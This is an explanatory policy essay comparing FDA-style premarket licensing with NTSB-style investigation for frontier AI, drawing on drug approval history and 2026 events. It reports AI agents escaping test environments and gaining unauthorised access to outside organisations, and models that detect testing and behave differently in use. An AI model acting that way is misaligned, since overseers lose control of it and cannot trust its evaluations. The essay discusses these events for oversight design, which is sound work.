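# Investigating AI incidents after release or approving AI models before it: the NTSB and FDA models compared

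## Approval before release and investigation after the fact

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds out why an aircraft, train or ship crashed and recommends changes to prevent a repeat. Since 2016, people who want public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) have used both agencies as models. An "FDA for AI" would examine a powerful AI model before its release and could block it. An "NTSB for AI" would investigate after something had gone wrong and publish the cause.

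### What the two agencies do

A company with a new medicine has to test it on animals and then on people, and send the results to the FDA. The agency's reviewers judge whether the drug works for its stated use and whether the benefit is worth the risk. Selling the drug is illegal until they approve it. Requiring a government body's approval before a product can be sold or released is called premarket approval, or more commonly licensing in the AI debate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, favors the way this would put the burden on companies to vet their systems before public release. The institute also warns that approval can decline into "check-box certification", and that the industry can capture the agency meant to oversee it.

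The NTSB investigates accidents but does not grant approvals. When an airliner crashes, its investigators go to the site, recover the flight recorders, interview witnesses and eventually publish a report. The report ends in safety recommendations, each addressed to a named recipient who is free to decline it. After a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 33 recommendations. In September 2026, the board rated 11 of the FAA's replies unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions nearby aircraft are broadcasting. According to the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, this equipment could have warned the jet's pilot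 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The board could criticize the FAA's replies publicly, but it could not order the agency to act.

The FAA and the FDA are regulators, bodies that can make binding rules, grant or withdraw permission, or impose penalties. The NTSB is an investigation board, a public body that determines why an accident happened and recommends changes but cannot make rules or impose penalties.

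| | FDA (new drugs) | NTSB (transport accidents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it acts | Before sale, and again if problems appear later | After an accident |
| What sets it in motion | A company's application | A crash or other serious event |
| Who must produce the evidence | The company | The board's investigators, with technical help from the manufacturers, operators and unions involved |
| What it can compel | Trial data, safety reports, inspections, label changes | Testimony, documents, access to wreckage and recorders |
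| What it can forbid | Sale of an unapproved drug; it can also withdraw approval | Nothing |
| What it leaves behind | A decision, and a label stating approved uses and known risks | A public report on the cause, with safety recommendations |

Much of the disagreement about AI is over what happens under each approach when nobody knows whether something is safe. A drug whose safety is unknown stays off the market, and the company pays to find out. If an investigation board is the only safeguard, a practice that may be dangerous continues until an accident prompts an investigation.

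### What stands in for the drug, and for the crash

Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators often define it by the amount of computation used to train a model. At a May 2023 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a computation threshold would be the easiest line to draw but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he said would be harder to write but more accurate.

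A drug has a clear moment of sale, but an AI model can do a great deal of work before any customer sees it because developers use their own models internally. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal deployment, which may come before public release or happen without one.

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of data on how a system behaves once people are using it. It looks for patterns across many uses, while an accident investigation starts from one event and traces its causes.

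People who write about AI use the word "incident" more broadly than people in aviation do. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?* (2023) reprints an explanation of the aviation terms from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, unless it burns them, which makes it an accident. An AI incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, so the term includes what a pilot would call an accident. A near miss is an event that did no harm, or was not itself an incident, but could easily have led to one. Each reporting law defines these terms differently.

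### The early proposals

The FDA model was proposed some months before the NTSB model. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), a post Andrew Tutt published on a legal blog in March, suggested an agency that could keep especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, expanded the idea into a law review article with the same title (2017).

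The article starts with failures that nobody could explain with certainty. Watson, the IBM program that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and its engineers could offer only several possible reasons. Tesla also had competing theories about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot. Tutt concludes that lawsuits after the fact would be too slow and too blunt, because courts would struggle to trace a harm to an algorithm and then to a responsible person. The difficulty of explaining failures also counts partly against an investigation board, because outsiders may do no better than a system's makers. Opacity makes approval just as difficult, and Tutt concedes that it may be almost impossible to predict when and how such systems will fail.

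The agency Tutt proposed in 2017 would have left most algorithms alone. It would have sorted them by how predictable and explainable they were, set standards, required some disclosure, and reserved premarket approval for the most dangerous uses. In his example, the maker of a self-driving car might have to show with 95% statistical confidence that the car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure taken from American roads in 2012. The agency could also approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only and penalise its use elsewhere. This approach suits driving, which has a stated purpose and countable failures. A general-purpose model that writes essays, code and legal advice has neither, and Tutt's article does not solve that problem.

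Tutt argues against waiting by citing the FDA's own history. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA authority to review drugs before sale. In the early 1960s the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects led Congress to impose strict rules on clinical trials. Tutt concludes that government should act on algorithms before they cause a comparable disaster. Someone who favours investigation could argue from the same events that Congress knew what to demand of drug companies because it knew what had gone wrong, and that regulators of a new technology may not know what to test for until they have studied some failures.

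Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for his work on interface design, proposed the other model, a National Algorithms Safety Board, in a journal article in November 2016. His plan was broader than the NTSB model its name suggests. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a set of lecture slides (Shneiderman, 2017), listed the FDA and FAA under planning oversight and the NTSB under retrospective analysis, and called for both. Quartz's report on the lecture, *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, described a board that would review how high-stakes programs work, disclose its findings, and investigate failures. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman put planning oversight first and the public study of disasters after it.

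According to GeekWire, he also called in 2019 for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm" to give investigators the data they would need, and allowed that the board might be a team of specialists who join other agencies' investigations. By March 2023 he was asking, in an essay summarised by Maryland Today, whether a new board should do the work or whether existing agencies such as the FDA could take it on.

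### The licensing debate of 2023

Two months later, the Senate hearing made licensing the leading idea. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment and audits by independent experts. He had mainly later systems in mind, rather than those on sale at the time. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He also asked for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI. When pressed on licences, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes".

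Altman also told the senators that OpenAI releases its models step by step because people and institutions need experience with imperfect systems to learn their limits and what rules they require. If he was right, strict approval would be harder to carry out, because some of the evidence a licensing agency would want does not exist until after release.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed rules for both before and after release. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. To qualify, a company would have needed programmes for testing models before deployment and reporting adverse incidents afterwards. The public would also have had a database of significant incidents. Congress did not enact the framework. Meanwhile, the NTSB model had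 almost disappeared from discussion. OODA Loop remarked in 2023 that people in the new round of debate seldom mentioned a review board.

### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

In May 2026 the White House, which had opposed regulating AI, revived the idea of approval. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described plans for an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Officials were worried about what models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer networks. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, who wanted future models released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Axios reported that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.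 The order of June 2026 largely followed their approach. It set up a voluntary scheme and, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out, expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing.

In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic afterwards warned that its own models had also left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, finds in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the investigations into some of these events were voluntary and limited, and that they produced concrete lessons but left important questions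 open. By 8 September, experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

The breakouts give each side evidence for its position but also raise a problem for it. Supporters of approval can point out that leading developers failed to contain their own systems. But these agents escaped during testing, which is supposed to supply the evidence for approval, so a check at release would have come too late. Those who favour investigation can point out that no public body was responsible for finding out what happened. But a board that learns from failures depends on the harm from them staying limited, as it has so far.

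### The question

Aviation and medicine both combine approval before release with investigation afterward. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it, and the NTSB investigates crashes of approved aircraft. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug. "FDA" and "NTSB" are therefore shorthand for approval and investigation, and each agency's record depends on having both in place.

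The shorthand also combines two choices that legislators can make separately, namely when an official examines a system and whether the official's conclusions are binding. The June 2026 order provides for an examination before release but no veto. Marcus's monitoring agency would act after release and could force a product's withdrawal. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on an intermediate design, a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

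People who call for an NTSB for AI may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that an investigation board should replace approval. Developers would release models without needing permission, and the board would watch closely and learn from each failure. The weaker claim is that a board should either come first, while nobody is sure which tests approval should require, or work alongside approval and catch the problems it misses.

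The weaker claim can hold even if many investigations fail, because a board that explains only some failures still tells the people who design tests what to look for. The strong claim is much more vulnerable, because it holds only if early failures are small enough to recover from, somebody notices them, investigators can find the cause, and someone with power acts on the findings. The NTSB can send its recommendations to the FAA, but it found a third of the FAA's responses on the Washington collision unacceptable. A federal AI board created today would have no such regulator for frontier models and would have to address most of its recommendations to the developers themselves.

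## How FDA approval works before and after a product is sold

A drug company deals with the FDA for years before it applies for approval to sell a drug. It needs the agency's agreement to begin testing in people, and it must report serious side effects during the trials. The FDA continues to monitor the drug once it is on sale, but with weaker powers, some of which it has had only since 2007.

### From the laboratory to the label

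A company with a promising molecule first tests it in cells and animals, mainly to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. It then files an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, the manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trials. FDA reviewers have 30 days to object, according to *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research. They can delay or stop a trial with a clinical hold if, for example, the risk to participants is unreasonable or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the design, which the company may disregard as long as the trial meets federal standards.

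Human testing has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to see how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease and helps researchers decide what the Phase 3 trials should measure. Phase 3 trials enroll 300 to 3,000 patients, last one to four years, and test whether the drug helps. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs get past Phase 1, 33% past Phase 2, and 25% to 30% past Phase 3. Multiplied together, those rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get past all three phases.

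The company submits a marketing application with everything it has learned about the drug and a proposed label. FDA physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists review the data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. Because the burden of proof is on the company, the FDA can refuse an unclear case without showing that the drug is useless or harmful.

The FDA recently changed how much proof it requires to approve a drug. It had generally wanted two pivotal trials, the large studies on which an approval rests. BioPharma Dive traces that standard to the 1960s. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial plus confirming evidence, which can come from animal models, related drugs or records of ordinary treatment. In February 2026 two senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced that one trial would be the default (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for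 FDA Approval*, 2026). An approval agency can evidently loosen its standard a good deal without a new law. Former FDA leaders objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). Makary, then the commissioner, resigned in May, and by December the government was naming another acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

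The FDA aims to meet its review deadline for 90% of applications. The deadline is ten months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that would improve significantly on existing treatments. For a new molecule, this period now starts after a 60-day check of the application. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For a difficult or novel drug, the agency may also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then vote. The FDA usually follows the vote but does not have to.

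If the FDA rejects a drug, it lists the deficiencies and the company can try again. An approved drug goes on sale with its most serious risks in a boxed warning at the top of the label. The label restricts the company's marketing far more than it restricts doctors, who may legally prescribe the drug for conditions the label doesn't list.

### Who pays

The company pays for the trials, which cost far more than the review, and it also pays fees to the FDA. The fee for an application with clinical data will be $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, the professional society for people who handle these applications. Application fees supply 20% of the drug program's fee revenue and annual fees on products supply the other 80%, according to the Federal Register notice for fiscal 2026.

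This arrangement gives the agency enough reviewers, but it also requires the FDA to submit its budgets regularly to the companies whose products it judges. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this as a significant weakening of the agency's power. Congress has to renew the fees every five years. The current law runs out in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

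### The lighter routes

Many products that the FDA allows onto the market never go through the full approval process. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most Class II devices that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Class III devices, which include many implants, carry the most risk and normally require full premarket approval.

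| Route | Typical product | What the company has to show | Standard fee, fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary drug approval | A new medicine | It works for the stated use, and the benefits outweigh the risks | $4,600,753 |
| Accelerated drug approval | A drug for a serious disease with poor treatments | An effect on an indirect measure likely to predict a benefit, with confirmation later | $4,600,753 |
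| Device premarket approval | A pacemaker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data | $636,732 |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device | Known controls can keep the risks acceptable | $191,020 |
| 510(k) clearance | A new version of an infusion pump | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | $28,653 |

Clearance by similarity is cheap and quick, and most AI medical devices have used it. It would also be tempting to use for AI models, since developers release new versions every few months and each resembles the one before. But the comparison device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and after enough steps, a product can differ a great deal from anything tested in patients. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, reached American patients through 510(k) clearance without a clinical trial.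 The company recalled it in 2010 because too many of the implants were failing.

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before its benefit is confirmed. A cancer drug, for example, may qualify because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer, and the company must then run a trial to find out. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 33 later converted to ordinary approval, 11 were off the market, and 8 still had accelerated approval. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of the 52, usually a new warning, but only two withdrawals were for safety.

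Accelerated approval works badly when the later trial fails and the company resists withdrawal. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval the next year. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the approval lasted until April 2023.

### Vioxx

Trials are too small to reveal some harms. Most pivotal trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, the chance of no cases among 1,000 people given the drug is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%. Among 3,000 people, it is still 55%.

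In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck had designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The drug turned out to cause heart attacks and strokes. These are common in older people anyway, so a doctor whose 70-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the painkiller.

The first strong sign of heart risk came from a trial that Merck ran to prove Vioxx's stomach benefit. It gave about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. The FDA could not simply order new label wording at that time,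 so it had to negotiate with Merck, and the label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002.

Another trial settled the question. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, this time comparing it with a placebo. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from one health plan's patients to the whole country, but even a much smaller number would be a very large harm from an approved drug.

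CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* notes that the FDA approved Vioxx just before its review deadline. A few more weeks of review probably would not have helped, because the naproxen trial had barely begun and the polyp trial had not started. Only a larger, longer trial before sale, designed to measure heart attacks among other outcomes, could have given an answer in time.

### What the FDA can do after sale

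In 2007 Congress gave the FDA several of the powers it had lacked over Vioxx. The agency can now require safety studies after approval, order label changes, and restrict a drug's distribution. Thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects in the early 1960s, is now sold under such restrictions to treat complications of leprosy and a blood cancer. Only certified prescribers and pharmacies may supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.

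The oldest source of warnings is the adverse-event report. Companies must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. These reports are useful for spotting strange events, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. It is hard to measure risk from them because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble.

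The 2007 law therefore required the FDA to build a system for searching health data directly. The system, called Sentinel, is a network of insurers and health systems that keep their own records. The FDA sends them a query, and each runs it on its own data and returns summary results. An early use shows why it helps to know how many people take a drug. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Insurance data showed that patients taking dabigatran did not have a higher rate of bleeding than new users of warfarin, the older standard drug. The agency concluded that doctors had probably been reporting more bleeding because dabigatran was new.

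The system is most visibly lax about follow-up studies. The FDA orders them routinely, but companies are slow to finish them. Of 110 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 carried at least one requirement for such a study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies made 85 study commitments for the new drugs of 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later, a figure cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). RAPS searched the FDA's warning letters from 2012 onward and found only one about a late follow-up study. An agency spokesperson replied that the FDA gives firms a chance to correct the problem voluntarily before it seeks penalties.

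The FDA can take a drug off the market, but the process is slow if the company fights it, as with Makena. Most drug recalls are voluntary, as when Merck withdrew Vioxx, though the FDA can press hard for one. The AI Now Institute judges that both the agency's ability to act and its record of success drop significantly once a product is on sale.

### How often problems appear later

The best-known count of safety events after approval comes from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). It covered all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, tracking them until February 2017 for safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings, and FDA safety communications to doctors and the public. There were 123 such events, affecting 71 of the products (32%). For half of the affected products, the first event came at least 4.2 years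 after approval.

The 32% overstates how often approval fails, though people often cite it as a failure rate. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were warnings, and most of those drugs stayed in use because they were still worth taking for many patients. But the count includes only harms that somebody noticed and the FDA acted on, so it may miss problems like Vioxx's that are hard to detect among common illnesses.

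A later, broader study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), examined 560 products approved from 2001 through 2019 and found later safety actions for 130 of them, or 23%. It also examined whether the 2007 law had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the products approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved after it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Among the products that had an action in those five years, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Faster action is consistent with better monitoring, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law was responsible.

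### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has argued that review deadlines make approval less reliable. The FDA risks losing fee income if it misses its targets, so reviewers have a reason to finish in the last weeks before a deadline. In March 2008 he reported that 14% of drugs approved near their deadlines later had severe safety problems, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter conceded some of them and published revised figures that July of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

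*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that FDA approvals cluster just before deadlines. Among priority drugs still waiting under the six-month clock, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before Congress introduced deadlines. The paper also compared 337 drugs by when in the review cycle the FDA had approved them. Compared with the others, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

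Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once both problems were fixed.

It seems well established that approvals pile up just before the deadline, but the effect on safety is uncertain. Downing and colleagues, a separate team, also found more later safety events among near-deadline approvals, at 1.9 times the rate for other drugs. But they found less than half the usual rate among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone is probably not the cause. Drugs with worrying data take longer to debate and are more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives. That could produce much of the pattern even if the reviewers never rushed. The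 agency has nonetheless kept experimenting with faster decisions. A controversial voucher program offered selected companies a review in one to two months, but it had been shelved by November 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week*.

### What approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell describe the core of the FDA model as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Companies run trials they would otherwise skip because the agency can veto their products, and the agency uses the trial results to decide whether to do so. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions the FDA did not create alone.

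A drug is a fixed product. Every pill contains the same molecule in a stated dose, so one patient's outcome is evidence about the next patient's, and doctors can add up thousands of cases. A drug also has a defined use. The application specifies a disease and a group of patients, so researchers know whom to enroll and reviewers can weigh a specific benefit against the risks.

The outcomes are mostly measurable too. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and they know which blood tests reveal it and how often to expect it. Regulators know where most problems tend to occur, though they won't anticipate all of them. Even a measurable outcome can be missed. Heart attacks are easy to count, but in the case of Vioxx, nobody counted them in the right comparison for five years.

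The remaining condition is that a firm cannot sell without the agency's approval and cannot easily work in secret. Trials need hospitals and patients, and insurers seldom pay for an unapproved medicine. A company that is refused approval loses the whole market for its drug, whereas large technology firms can treat a fine as a budget item, as the AI Now Institute notes. New drugs also earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a company with a profitable medicine has reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge its next application.

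## Licensing frontier AI before release

The most detailed plan for licensing frontier AI in the United States is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows more from the FAA than from the FDA. The FAA approves each new aircraft design through a process called type certification. Salvador was impressed by the results, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year. Airlines, air traffic controllers and the NTSB also contributed to that record, which ended with the Washington collision five months after the paper was published.

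What a license would mean depends on which agency it is modeled on. FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. FAA engineers mostly check a design against written requirements, such as that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has features the rules do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did with 32 for the Airbus A380. To license AI the FAA's way, an agency would need a list of requirements complete enough that any model meeting all of them is safe to release. Salvador does not supply one, and says an adequate list would probably be longer than the plan itself, which is about 60 pages.

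### A license in five stages

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. It would license AI models and leave the products built on them to other rules. A developer would need a license only if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model had reached that threshold when Salvador wrote. The agency could also review a smaller model if its design was unusual.

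| Stage | What the developer does | What the agency decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Whether the project needs a license |
| Before training | Describes the model, its data and its security, and predicts its abilities at points during training | Whether training may start, and in which data centers |
| Training | Tests saved versions against the predictions and drafts a test plan | Which requirements the finished model must meet, and whether to pause training |
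| Testing | Runs the agreed tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether the developer may release the model, and for which uses |
| After release | Repeats tests, reports incidents and gives notice of changes | Whether to suspend or revoke the license, or impose a fine |

A board of agency officials and outside machine-learning experts would decide at each stage. Its most unusual evidence would be the developer's own forecast, made before training, of how well the model should perform at various points, with a margin of error. If the model was already as good as any in existence a third of the way through training, and still improving fast, the board could halt the run. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because forecasting too high would commit them to expensive security they did not need, and forecasting too low could get their training paused.

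In the testing stage, the agency would have full access to the model's internals. Its staff would watch some of the developer's experiments, repeat a sample without saying in advance which ones, and build a private set of tests. They would look for the worst behavior users could bring out. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), staff would also try retraining the model to remove its safeguards, since anyone could then do the same.

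Approval would come as a "model deployment card" listing the permitted uses. Any other use would be illegal, including use inside the company. This is much stricter than a drug label, since doctors may legally prescribe drugs for uses not on the label. A developer whose model failed a requirement could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a license covering fewer uses.

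### Making companies find out

Under this plan, a developer would have to say what its model can do and defend that answer to regulators who could refuse to approve the model. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's greatest lesson for AI may be that requiring approval produces knowledge. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them.

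AI developers already test their models, often by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The AI Now Institute objects that the company chooses the methods and measures, and that a search for flaws does not show whether a product works. Before a drug trial, the manufacturer and the FDA agree on what will count as success. The agency also analyzes the manufacturer's data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. The institute wants similar evidence of benefit from AI companies, because without it nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking. This would be hard to require for a general-purpose model, because its developer may claim only that it is useful.

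A government can require test results without having the power to veto a release. Biden's order required developers to report some of their results, but no approval depended on them. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a veto makes companies test more because the regulator usually wants more certainty than a company would on its own. The FDA has had trouble getting companies to finish follow-up studies once a drug is on sale, which supports this.

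The best argument for approval over investigation is probably that an investigation board can demand whatever records a company kept, and run its own tests, only after something has gone wrong.

The AI Now Institute finds FDA methods most workable for particular applications, such as a hiring tool, where an agency can ask whether the product does its job. It considers that identifying all possible harms of the underlying general-purpose model in advance may be intractable, and it does not conclude that the government should license frontier models. It would require developers to document these models and their training data, and it suggests borrowing from bank regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

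### What exactly gets the license

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a frontier model, unlike a drug, has no fixed identity. Its developer can retrain it, a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on the customer's own data), and either can build software around it that makes it more capable. The agency has to decide which of these changes creates a new product, and whether an incident involving one version is evidence about the others.

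Frequent updates make this harder. Salvador assumed a new generation of models every one or two years, much slower than the pace of releases in 2026. The plan has a lighter procedure for safety fixes after release: the developer notifies the agency and repeats some of the tests while the model stays in use. A similar procedure would probably have to cover most updates. It would then resemble 510(k) clearance for medical devices and could go wrong in the same way.

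Tools also make licensing harder. In 2024 Salvador could treat a model as a program that takes in and produces text, but agents like the one that breached Hugging Face do much more. A deployment card could limit the tools that a developer supplies, but business customers also connect models to their own databases, email accounts and payment systems. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that these customers might need licenses too, but most of them know far less about the model than its developer does and could not test it as well.

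An AI model can also cause harm before its release, unlike a drug that is shelved after failing its trials. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, and the July breach began during testing. This is a good reason to require a license before training, as Salvador proposes, even though it gives the government far more control over AI research than the FDA has over a chemist's work.

### Harms without probabilities

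Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate the risks of frontier AI the way FDA reviewers estimate those of a drug. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With AI, they add, people may not even be able to complete the list. Regulators tend to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what has already happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, officials' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

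AI is not necessarily easier to test than drugs, even though a computer can run millions of trials overnight. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous no more than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations without a failure, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 is about 5%. An automated system can run that many, but the calculation holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

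The second condition has become doubtful. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use, and some models of 2026 can detect when they are being tested. Salvador discusses a similar deception by people, in which Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned of the devices in August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. An AI model may pick up such behavior in training without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it, in which case no employee could alert regulators.

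Testers can partly get around this by studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and by watching it in settings closer to ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell expect different kinds of test to make up for one another's weaknesses. Salvador adds that a license may not need exact probabilities, since an agency could require developers to reduce each risk as far as is practicable. That seems right, but the agency would still have to name the risks and find a reliable test for each. Salvador sorts 13 challenges to licensing by seriousness and places both tasks among the five "deep" ones, which need much more work before approval could succeed.

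### Risks that spread, and rules that are hard to enforce

A dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and they can read the warning first, but an AI model can hurt people who have never used it. A warning label does little to protect them, and neither does a strict license in their own country if a developer elsewhere releases a dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicine. They have some hope that countries will adopt such rules, because European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and moved toward the American standard, even though one might have expected companies to pull the United States down to the European level.

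Domestic enforcement depends on an agency's ability to detect violations. Training a frontier model takes so much hardware and money that Salvador considers secret training a "shallow" challenge, one that inspectors and reporting rules for data centers could handle. Secret use is a "deep" challenge, because a company could finish a training run the agency supervised, copy the model, and immediately let its own engineers use the copy. It could also show the agency one model and release another. Salvador suggests hardware checks that identify a model, along with protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

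Salvador also thinks that AI companies would rarely cheat because, like drug companies, they would soon need approval for their next product. But this incentive to comply weakens if a company believes its current model will put it permanently ahead.

### How approval could still work

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models before release may not exist yet. Approval would become more practical if a small number of companies continued to build the leading models, agencies could detect large training runs, and researchers agreed on standard tests for the worst risks. In the meantime, governments could learn from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

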